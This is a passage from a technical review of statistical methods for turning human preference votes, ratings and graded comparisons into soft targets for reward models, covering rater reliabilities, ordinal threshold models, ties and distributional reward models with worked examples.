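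Least squares cannot use the 10-to-0 result, because its normal score is infinite. It is also inefficient for lopsided pairs, because it weights all pairs equally even though lopsided pairs have noisier scores. With 25 votes, a normal score has a standard error of about 0.25 when the true probability is 0.5 and about 0.42 when it is 0.95. Tsukida and Gupta simulated ten options with 25 votes per pair and found that least squares did worse as the true utilities moved apart. They recommend maximum likelihood with a normal prior when the options differ by at least one standard deviation.

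### Giving each rater a reliability

Up to this point every vote has counted equally. Jin and colleagues give each rater u a reliability γᵤ, so that the probability of that rater preferring i to j becomes F(γᵤ(μᵢ − μⱼ)). They call this the heterogeneous Thurstone model. Its log-likelihood is

ℓ(μ, γ) = Σᵤ Σ log F(γᵤ(μᵢ − μⱼ)),

where the inner sum runs over the votes of rater u and i is always the response that the rater chose. A rater with γᵤ = 0 is flipping coins, and one with a large γᵤ nearly always picks the response with the higher utility. A vote's influence on the utilities is also proportional to γᵤ at any given fitted probability, so unreliable raters count for less.

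The extra parameters leave the unit of utility undetermined again, because doubling every utility and halving every reliability gives the same vote probabilities. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes constraining either the utilities to average 0 or the reliabilities to average 1. An analyst needs both constraints, because the first fixes the zero and the second fixes the unit. The choice of unit does not affect the soft targets, because the probability depends only on the product of reliability and utility gap.

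The log-likelihood is concave in the utilities and in the reliabilities separately, but not jointly. Jin and colleagues therefore alternate between small steps on each, starting with every reliability at 1. They tested the method on crowd workers' judgments of which of two countries has more people and which of two English texts is harder to read. They measured success by Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that is 1 when they agree completely. For 15 countries, fitting reliabilities raised τ from 0.752 with ordinary Bradley-Terry to 0.790, which means 11 of the 105 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 13. For 490 texts, τ rose from 0.347 to 0.376.

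The gains were much larger in simulations where a third of the raters reversed the true order. In one such setting, τ rose from 0.44 to 0.85. Jin and colleagues call these raters "adversarial", and the model handles them by allowing their reliability to be negative.

A rater with unusual but sincere tastes can look the same. Suppose ten raters judge many pairs of answers, one detailed and one brief. Six raters choose the detailed answer 90% of the time, and the other four choose the brief one 90% of the time, so the detailed answer wins 58% of votes on average. If reliabilities cannot be negative, the best fit gives the four dissenters a reliability of 0, even though they are exactly as consistent as the majority. The target for the detailed answer is then 0.90 if it is computed for a "reliable" rater, or 0.74 if it averages the fitted probabilities of all ten raters.

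Allowing negative reliabilities improves the fit and gives the correct average over raters, 0.58. The fitted utilities, however, describe only the majority's preferences. Every dissenting vote for a brief answer counts as evidence that the detailed answer has the higher utility. The likelihood can't be used to determine which camp is right, because reversing the signs of all the utilities and all the reliabilities leaves it unchanged. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that by starting every reliability at 1, they assume that most raters are trustworthy.

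The assumption suits the tasks these researchers had in mind. Jin and colleagues chose country populations because anyone can look up the answer, whereas film rankings depend on taste. Xie and colleagues consider couriers who judge the difficulty of delivery routes, and attribute disagreement to differences in expertise. They prove that if raters differ only in reliability, modelling those differences gives more precise utility estimates in large samples. But disagreements about chatbot answers mostly concern matters such as length or how to read an unclear prompt, where a low γ may indicate a different preference rather than low reliability. Repeated votes on the same pairs can help the developer distinguish the two.

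Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, object to reliability models on these grounds. Their model gives each response a consensus utility and adjusts it for each rater along a few learned dimensions of taste. In a book recommender, for example, one dimension might rank science fiction novels, and each reader would have a weight for how closely they share that ranking. On a dataset of judgments about which arguments are convincing, modelling personal preferences improved predictions of the consensus, and modelling the consensus improved predictions for individuals.

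### Sharing strength across prompts

Fitting a separate utility to every response works only when each response appears in many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts public chatbot rankings with typical preference datasets. The rankings had about 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. A typical preference dataset has N responses and only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears once. Even in theory, reliably estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons.

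In such a dataset, the comparison graph consists of thousands of separate pairs. Making utility a function of the text links these pairs, because a vote about one prompt then also affects the utilities of similar responses to other prompts. In the simplest version, utility is a weighted sum of numerical features, fitted by logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Sun and colleagues prove that a network working from fixed text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) can learn the preference probabilities as the data grow, if the true utility function is smooth enough and training comes close to the best fit.

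A Gaussian process is the main alternative to a network. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the utilities of any finite set of responses have a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses a kernel, a formula that gives responses with similar features a high covariance. If two responses have prior means of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, learning that one has a utility of 1 raises the expected utility of the other to 0.8. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces the use of this method for preferences to Chu and Ghahramani in 2005. The advantages it lists include flexibility without a fixed formula for utility and an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

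This uncertainty affects the soft target. In the version that Simpson and Gurevych use, the target for A over B is

Φ((f_A − f_B) / √(1 + C_AA + C_BB − 2C_AB)),

where f_A and f_B are the estimated utilities and C is the covariance matrix of the remaining uncertainty about them. With an estimated gap of 1 and no uncertainty, the target is 0.84. If the uncertainty about the gap has a variance of 1, the target is 0.76. The matrix C describes how little the analyst knows about the utilities. It is a different thing from a covariance in the utilities themselves, which would remain even with unlimited votes.

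The drawback is that a standard Gaussian process needs memory proportional to the square of the number of responses and time proportional to the cube. HelpSteer3 has about 81,000 responses, so the covariance matrix alone would take more than 50 gigabytes. Simpson and Gurevych avoid this by using a small set of reference points and processing a random subset of the data at each step.

### Two stages or one

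A developer can fit utilities first, compute targets from them, and then train the reward model on those targets. Or the developer can train the reward model directly on the votes, which is maximum likelihood with a neural network in place of the separate utilities. In the simplest case, both methods give the same result, even though fitting utilities first corrects each vote share using the others.

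To see why, write d = rᵢ − rⱼ for the gap between two reward scores. For a pair with n votes and a target t, the log loss under Bradley-Terry is

n[log(1 + eᵈ) − td].

The target appears in the loss only in the term ntd. Summing this term over all pairs and grouping by score shows that the targets affect the loss only through each response's total wins. A Bradley-Terry fit with a free utility for each response and no prior reproduces those totals exactly. In the worked example, the fitted targets of 0.65 and 0.85 give A an expected 15 wins in 20 votes, as do the raw shares of 0.70 and 0.80. The loss is therefore the same function of the network's weights with fitted targets as with raw votes, so both train the same reward model. The argument also applies to DPO.

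Using Thurstone's model in the first stage breaks the equality only slightly, with the least-squares targets giving A 14.8 expected wins instead of 15. Filling in targets for pairs that nobody compared changes how much weight each gap receives in training, but it adds no evidence, because the reward scores already imply a probability for every pair.

A prior in the first stage does change the result by smoothing it, though adding imaginary votes to the direct method could have a similar effect. A Gaussian process smooths the result across similar texts. When the reward model learns from the same texts and votes, the Gaussian process has an advantage only if its kernel measures similarity between texts better than the network does.

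The first stage adds information when it uses data that the reward model's loss leaves out, such as who cast each vote. A first stage that estimates rater reliabilities can discount a rater who answered at random on hundreds of pairs, which an ordinary reward model cannot do. This does not strictly require two stages, because the developer could multiply the score gap by the rater's reliability γᵤ inside the reward model's own loss and learn the reliabilities and rewards together. Simpson and Gurevych fit the consensus and the individual tastes jointly in this way, although with Gaussian processes instead of a reward network.

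Xie and colleagues use two stages, but for a different purpose. They fit the heterogeneous Thurstone model, keep only the resulting ranking, and make the smallest adjustments to another model's scores that put them in that order. This combination was more accurate than human judgments or model scores alone. The second stage helps because the model's scores include magnitudes, which the ranking lacks, so the result is little evidence on whether training twice on the same votes helps.

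Separate stages are still convenient because the developer can inspect the targets before an expensive training run and reuse them for several models. However, training then treats each target as known, so a target of 0.64 from ten votes carries as much weight as one from a thousand unless the developer also supplies the vote counts or the uncertainty.

How much the exact target matters depends on what the reward model is for. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to rank responses correctly. Moving a target from 0.70 to 0.64 leaves A ahead of B, so the change matters only if the developer uses the size of the score gap or the probability itself. The first stage needs data beyond the votes to learn more about the size of that gap, and many raters have already provided some by scoring each response.

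## Using ratings and graded preferences

A vote gives only the direction of a preference. A score from 1 to 5, or an answer such as "slightly better", also gives some information about the size of the utility gap. But the numbers on such a scale only label ordered categories. The step from 2 to 3 may differ in size from the step from 4 to 5, and two raters may mean different things by a 4.

### Ratings as intervals of utility

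The ordered probit model treats a score as a latent utility that the rater has sorted into a category. At the moment of scoring, the utility is μ + ε, where μ is the response's mean utility and ε is normal noise with standard deviation s. Four thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄, cut the utility line into five intervals, and the rater gives a score of k when the utility falls between τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. With τ₀ = −∞ and τ₅ = ∞,

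P(score k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/s) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/s).

Replacing Φ with σ gives the ordered logit model. The analyst fixes the zero and unit of the utility scale, then fits the utilities and thresholds together by maximum likelihood.

Suppose s = 1 and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Mean utility | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average score |
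|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% | 3.93 |
| 2 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 24% | 69% | 4.62 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 93% | 4.93 |

Raising the utility from 0 to 1 adds 0.93 to the average score, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.31, because most scores are already at the top of the scale. Average scores therefore understate the gap between two very good responses.

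Given the mean utilities a and b, the pairwise target is Φ((a − b)/(s√2)), the same form as in Thurstone's model. For mean utilities of 1 and 0, the target is 0.76. Counting how often the first response scores higher, with ties as halves, gives a similar 0.74. For mean utilities of 3 and 2, the model's target is still 0.76, but counting gives only 0.62 because both responses usually score 5.

### Raters who use the scale differently

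Suppose a lenient rater has thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and a strict rater has them at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The strict rater gives response A a 3, and the lenient rater gives response B a 4. B's raw score is one point higher, but a 3 from the strict rater covers utilities from 0.5 to 1.5, and a 4 from the lenient rater covers −0.5 to 0.5. The best-fitting utilities are the midpoints, 1 for A and 0 for B, so the soft target for preferring A to B is 0.76.

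This kind of error disappears if both raters score both responses, because leniency then raises both averages equally. Differences in spacing still cause trouble:

| | Thresholds | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| Second rater | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The first rater's two-point difference corresponds to about one unit of utility, and the second rater's one-point difference corresponds to about two units. With each rater's own thresholds, maximum likelihood gives A a utility of 0.29 and B a utility of 0.57, so the target for A is 0.42, even though A has the higher average score.

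Fitting separate thresholds costs four parameters per rater, or about 4,000 for the raters of HelpSteer2. A cheaper option is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends for benchmarks that use direct scores. In this model, the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 are

θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the ability of the model under evaluation, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the rater's severity and the thresholds τₖ are common to all raters. The paper argues that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced numbers causes errors that more data cannot fix.

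Adding one severity parameter per rater fixes the first example but not the second. A Rasch model gives every step up the scale the same weight for every rater, so it always ranks two responses by their total scores when the same raters scored both.

Neither repair can, on its own, separate a rater's leniency from the quality of the responses if nobody else scores them. The analyst could add the same constant to the lenient rater's thresholds and to the utilities of those responses without changing any probability. The developer must therefore have raters share some responses, or assign responses at random and assume that each rater's batch is equally good on average.

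Close agreement between raters doesn't prove that a scale works. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits Rasch models to scores from language models and finds that some thresholds are out of order, so some middle category is not the most likely score at any utility. Yet the models agreed closely on most items, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 for violence, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ordered probit could not have revealed the disordered thresholds, because it forces thresholds to be in order.

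### Ratings and comparisons on one scale

Many datasets contain both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines them by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary response, whose utility θ₀ the model learns. This links every rated response to the same imaginary one, which connects a comparison graph that would otherwise consist of separate pairs.

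Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use the same idea for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings:

P(thumbs up for i) = Φ(β₀(θᵢ − θ₀))

P(i over j) = Φ(β₁(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Both formulas share the utilities θ, but they have separate precisions, β₀ for ratings and β₁ for comparisons, because the two can differ in signal quality. Goldberger and Rudi cite evidence that one utility scale can fit human data well if the model allows this difference. A soft target predicts a vote, so it should use β₁. With β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 1, a utility gap of 1 gives a target of 0.84, but using β₀ by mistake would give 0.69.

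As in the model with rater reliabilities, the data do not determine the unit of utility. Goldberger and Rudi set it by fixing the prior variance of the utilities, then choose the other parameters from quantities that a developer can estimate more easily, such as the share of items that get a thumbs up. For example, if the prior variance and β₁ are both 1, a comparison of two random items matches their true order 80% of the time.

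The paper notes that a thumbs up can mean different things to different people, but its model uses the same threshold θ₀ for all raters and treats this variation as noise. The paper leaves learning a threshold for each rater to future work.

Combining ratings with comparisons helps most when the developer cares about the best responses. Fageot and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, a mixture beat either kind alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the algorithm directed comparisons to those items. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm also tends to ask for ratings first, which quickly separate good items from bad ones, and for comparisons of the good ones later. Using comparisons for the best items makes sense given the ceiling on scores, but both results come from simulated raters.

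### Thresholds for graded comparisons

Raters can also grade the comparison itself, as they did for MultiPref. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply ordered logit to such grades by placing thresholds on the gap between two reward scores. With K grades in each direction there are 2K thresholds, and a tie corresponds to the middle interval. If a grade covers the interval from l to u and the score gap is d, then

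P(grade) = σ(u − d) − σ(l − d).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together.

Suppose the four thresholds between MultiPref's five answers are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The loss for a single "slightly better" label for A is then lowest when A's score is 1 above B's, the middle of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and the soft target is σ(1), or 0.73. A plain vote for A would push the scores apart without limit, and "significantly better" still does because its interval has no upper end.

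If the reward model puts every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by a constant larger than 1 lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise the squared thresholds to stop the scores and thresholds from growing without limit. They also tried making the thresholds symmetric around 0, so that "slightly better" and "slightly worse" cover equally wide intervals. This halves the number of threshold parameters and usually worked better.

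They compared the method with three earlier ways of using grades, all of which rely on numbers that developers set by hand. They used each method to train three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows each method's accuracy on two tests of picking the better response, averaged over the six combinations of dataset and base model.

| Method | Use of the grade | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
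|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Subtracts up to 3 from the score gap before computing the loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | Multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | Uses a fixed target for each grade, such as 0.75 or 0.95 | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned symmetric thresholds | Fits the intervals to the data | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds did better than hand-set margins in nine of the twelve comparisons, equally well in one and worse in two. Afsharrad and colleagues ran each combination with a single random seed, and the best method changed from one base model to another, so a lead of one to three points is only modest evidence.

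Learned thresholds had a clearer advantage in predicting the grades themselves. On HelpSteer2's test set, they predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. Thresholds fitted to the margin model after it was trained reached 16.1% and 48.7%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model scored the wrong response higher, the score gap was 87% smaller than with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. That figure is hard to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all scores small. The number of mistakes, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

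They call their method the first principled framework for graded preferences in reward modelling, but the statistical idea is older. The bibliography of *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) lists a 1986 paper by Tutz on Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response.

### When a grade can serve as a probability

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the grade itself as a soft target, without thresholds: 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, and so on. Their only assumption, marginal unbiasedness, is that for any pair, the average coded grade over raters drawn from the population equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They suggest encouraging this by instructing raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people prefer the first response.

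Under this assumption, finer grades reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A rater who can answer only 0 or 1 is unbiased if they answer 1 with probability 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.16. If 0.5 is also available, the rater can answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The mean is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With five levels, answering 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.75 with probability 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.01.

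The log loss is linear in the target, so all three scales have the same expected loss and the same best score gap. Liu and colleagues prove that any unbiased graded scale has a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of binary votes. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on error on new data.

Their experiment simulated raters by treating the preference probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and generating labels from them. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels. On RewardBench, which was not part of the training data, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. A 2-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, though five levels were no better than three. The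 simulated labels were unbiased by construction, so the gains show how much graded labels could help if human raters were unbiased too.

Afsharrad and colleagues call the probabilities assigned to grades arbitrary. In their threshold model, "slightly better" describes the rater's own utility gap, and the data determine which gaps it covers. Under Liu and colleagues' guideline, it is instead the rater's prediction of how other people would choose.

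The difference matters whenever people share a mild preference. If everyone finds A slightly better and grades accordingly, the average coded grade is 0.75, although 100% of people prefer A. To follow the guideline, raters would have to answer "better", which requires knowing that everyone agrees with them. Liu and colleagues support relying on a crowd by citing Francis Galton's report that 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a fair averaged 1,197 pounds, when the true weight was 1,198. Raters have less to go on than the fairgoers, who could see the ox, because they rarely see other people's preferences.

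Afsharrad and colleagues' soft-label results don't settle the question, because the researchers assigned targets by hand to existing grades instead of collecting new grades under the guideline. Unless raters were told to follow such a guideline, a developer has little reason to treat their grades as population percentages, and learned thresholds are the safer choice.

### Ties

Developers often discard ties because a binary loss has no place for them, but a tie is evidence that two responses are close. The threshold model uses this evidence by treating a tie as its middle category. The idea goes back at least to Rao and Kupper in 1967, whose work *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) cites among the extensions of Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's models to ties. Their formula is

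P(A better) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + λeᵇ), with λ ≥ 1.

In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability that a rater prefers a response with utility a to one with utility b is σ(a − b − log λ), so the model is ordered logit with thresholds at −log λ and log λ. If log λ is 0.5, raters call a tie 24% of the time when the responses have equal utility and 11% of the time when the utilities differ by 2.

Liu and colleagues prefer to code a tie as 0.5. They argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often raters call a tie, and that λ and its equivalents for finer grades would be hard to tune. The second objection is much weaker when the thresholds are learned along with the reward scores, as in Afsharrad and colleagues' method.

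To test the value of ties, Liu and colleagues trained models on 32,768 simulated pairs, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were ties. Replacing a quarter of the decisive pairs with ties raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% for the larger model but left it almost unchanged for the smaller one, at 76.7%. Log loss, measured against the true probabilities, improved much more, falling from 1.04 to 0.33 for the smaller model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the larger one. This suggests that ties mainly curb overconfidence. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

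A rater may also mark a tie when unsure which response is better. A threshold model that puts both kinds of tie in the middle interval will treat this uncertainty as evidence of equal utility.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Shared thresholds assume that all raters mean about the same gap by "significantly better". *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids this assumption by using only the order of preference strengths within a stratum, a group of similar comparisons such as those by one rater. For two comparisons by the same rater, let d₁ be the score gap between winner and loser in the stronger one, and d₂ the gap in the weaker one. ResponseRank ranks the stronger comparison first, the weaker second, and an anchor with a fixed score of 0 last.

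It then applies the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place in a ranking with a probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The loss is

−log[e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1)] − log[e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)].

The first term rewards the model for making d₁ larger than both d₂ and 0, and the second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the weaker comparison. When a stratum has only one comparison, the loss is just the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix data with and without strength information. If a rater calls every preference significant, the ratings don't show which preferences are stronger.

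In simulations that used response times to indicate strength, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried several indicators of strength on MultiPref, averaging over 30 runs:

- Ranking pairs by agreement among the four raters raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry.
- Ranking by each rater's stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
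- Response times worked poorly, perhaps because raters also had to justify their choices and answer other questions.

The comparison did not include a model trained on MultiPref's vote shares, so it is unclear whether ranking by agreement has any advantage over soft targets made from the same four votes. The method also discards ties. It is designed only to put the gaps in the right order, so a developer who wants probabilities should check them against held-out votes.

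### Strong preferences and broad majorities

Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement as a stand-in for strength, but the two can come apart. Suppose four raters judge each of two pairs. For the first pair, all four call A slightly better. For the second, three call A significantly better and one calls B significantly better. The methods in this section and the earlier ones give these targets for A:

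| Method | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Vote share with one imaginary vote for each response | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Average grade, with "slightly better" as 0.75 and "significantly better" as 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Threshold model with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The average grade doesn't distinguish the pairs. The threshold model even reverses their order, giving the higher target to the pair that divided the raters, because it assumes the same amount of noise for every pair. Under that assumption, mild grades can only mean a small gap in utility, which implies frequent dissent. In the divided pair, the three strong grades for A outweigh the one against it.

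If the target is meant to predict how another rater will vote, ordering the pairs by vote share is correct. Grades should change a target only as far as they improve that prediction.

Strength of preference matters in other decisions, such as Kaufmann and colleagues' example of an AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally disastrous. The right choice depends on how much better the good outcome is, which the share of people who prefer it does not measure. A developer facing such choices should keep the average strength of preference alongside the vote share. Comparing strengths between people also requires assuming that their grades mean the same thing.

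A latent-utility model could represent both pairs correctly if the amount of noise could vary between pairs. The first pair would have a small gap and very little noise, and the second a larger gap and much more noise. The spread of raters' scores or grades across the thresholds provides some of the evidence needed to estimate each pair's noise.

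## Giving each response its own variance

A Gaussian reward model predicts two numbers for each response: the mean of its latent utility, r, and the standard deviation, s. The utility that a randomly drawn rater attaches to the response is then a normal variable with that mean and spread. If the utilities of A and B are independent, the probability that the rater prefers A is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

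This is Thurstone's Case III, except that a neural network predicts the means and variances from the text.

The model can represent both pairs that the threshold model put in the wrong order. If four raters all find A slightly better, a gap of 0.5 with spreads of 0.2 gives a target of 0.96. If three strongly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, a gap of 1.4 with spreads of 1.5 gives 0.75.

A model that gives each response its own variance can also distinguish responses that are nearly equal from responses that divide people. Two responses with means of 0 split the votes evenly whether their spreads are both 0.2 or both 2, but the two cases differ in comparisons with a third response. Against a response with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2, a response with a mean of 0 wins 0.02% of votes if its spread is 0.2 and 31% if its spread is 2.

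### What a single score measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a Bradley-Terry model learns from votes pooled over "hidden context", its term for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. The theory assumes unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, and lets each response's score take any value.

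They prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn one. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

A response with more wins gets a higher score because the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's total wins. If A won more votes than B but scored no higher, the model would give A no better a chance than B against any third response, and at most an even chance against B. A's expected wins then could not exceed B's, which contradicts the totals.

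Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Each response's Borda count includes a comparison with itself, which counts as half a win.

| Response | Utility | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has the highest mean and wins 60% of votes against each rival. B still has a higher Borda count than A because it beats C in 90% of votes. A Bradley-Terry fit to these shares gives a target of 0.46 for A over B, when it should be above 0.5.

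A Gaussian model avoids this error by giving A a large spread. With means of 5.7, 1.28 and 0 and spreads of 20, 0.7 and 0.7, it predicts 0.59 for A over B, 0.61 for A over C and 0.90 for B over C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry ranks responses by mean utility if the noise is independent and identically distributed across responses, except for some unusual distributions. The problem therefore arises when some responses divide raters more than others.

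A separate variance doesn't solve every problem with pooled votes, however. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. Students who need the grant gain far more from reading about it than the others lose, but each student's vote counts the same. A Gaussian model still gives the grant information the lower mean, because it gives the higher mean to whichever response in a pair most people chose.

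No method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose A has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, half the raters give B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, so B's average is 1. In another, half give it 1 and half give it −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split their votes evenly between A and B. A Gaussian model would assign A and B equal means in both cases, since a normal distribution has its mean at its median. The means and spreads of a Gaussian reward model therefore depend partly on the assumption that utilities are normally distributed.

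### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. In one version, the Gaussian reward model, the loss for a vote is the negative logarithm of the probability above. Like the noise in Thurstone's model, the predicted variance would remain even with unlimited data.

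In the other version, which is categorical, the network gives each response a probability distribution over ten evenly spaced utility levels between 0 and 1. The probability of preferring A to B is the chance that a draw from A's distribution is higher than a draw from B's, plus half the chance that the two are equal.

To test both versions, they used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts often gave away which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. They then measured r², the share of the variation in utility that the text of the responses explains:

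r² = Var(mean) / (Var(mean) + average variance).

For Gaussian models, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For categorical models, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values on the combined data show that both versions detect the hidden standard. The values aren't comparable between versions because the categorical loss depends only on the order of the ten levels. Spacing the levels unequally would fit the votes equally well but change r².

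The team also collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often reward models trained on both standards preferred the harmful response, and how often they matched human helpfulness judgments on ordinary prompts.

| Model and score | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
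|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the models slightly worse when the researchers scored responses by their means. The improvement came from scoring by the 1st percentile, which is r − 2.33s for a normal distribution and so penalises responses that divide raters. With 187 pairs, the Gaussian model's improvement over the ordinary one amounts to nine prompts, which is weak evidence. The categorical model improved on 22 prompts. A percentile score can be used to choose between responses, but it doesn't give the probability needed for a soft target.

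### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot capture the split when opinions form two camps, as they may. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that disagreement between raters in two datasets is often clustered or polarised, rather than a small scatter around a mean.

The shape of the utility distribution affects the targets. Suppose half the raters give a response a utility of 2 and half give it −2. Against a response that everyone values at 1, it wins 50% of votes. A normal distribution with the same mean (0) and standard deviation (2) predicts 31%.

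A categorical model can represent the two camps by putting half the probability on each of two levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops this approach by assigning a probability to each of several discrete quality levels. It starts from a general model in which quality can have any distribution, and shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case where that distribution is a Gumbel with a fixed shape. But ten levels require nine free probabilities per response, and pairwise votes often don't determine even a mean and a variance.

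### What comparisons leave undetermined

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to all the means in a Gaussian reward model leaves every preference probability the same, as does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own shift and multiplier. Choosing a zero and a unit once, as in Thurstone's model, is therefore not enough. A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether responses to a medical question are more divisive than responses to a request for a poem. A network can compare the two only to the extent that it carries over patterns from one prompt to another.

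Choosing a zero and a unit for each prompt still isn't enough if the prompt has few responses. As in Case III, three responses leave four unknowns and three equations. Both rows of this table have C's mean fixed at 0 and A's spread fixed at 1:

| | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Spread of A | Spread of B | Spread of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
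| Second solution | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.83 |

Both solutions give 0.64 for A over B, 0.64 for B over C and 0.76 for A over C. C is no more divisive than A in the first solution, but its spread is nearly twice as large in the second. Even with unlimited votes on these three pairs, an analyst could not determine which solution is right. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have only two responses per prompt, so there is only one probability from which to estimate two unknowns.

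The ambiguity doesn't affect targets for pairs that raters have compared, because all the solutions give the same target. It matters when a developer wants targets for other pairs, ranks responses by a low percentile, or treats s as a measure of disagreement. Fang and colleagues found that an ordinary Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted strongly correlated means and spreads, which suggests that it had not learned to separate the two.

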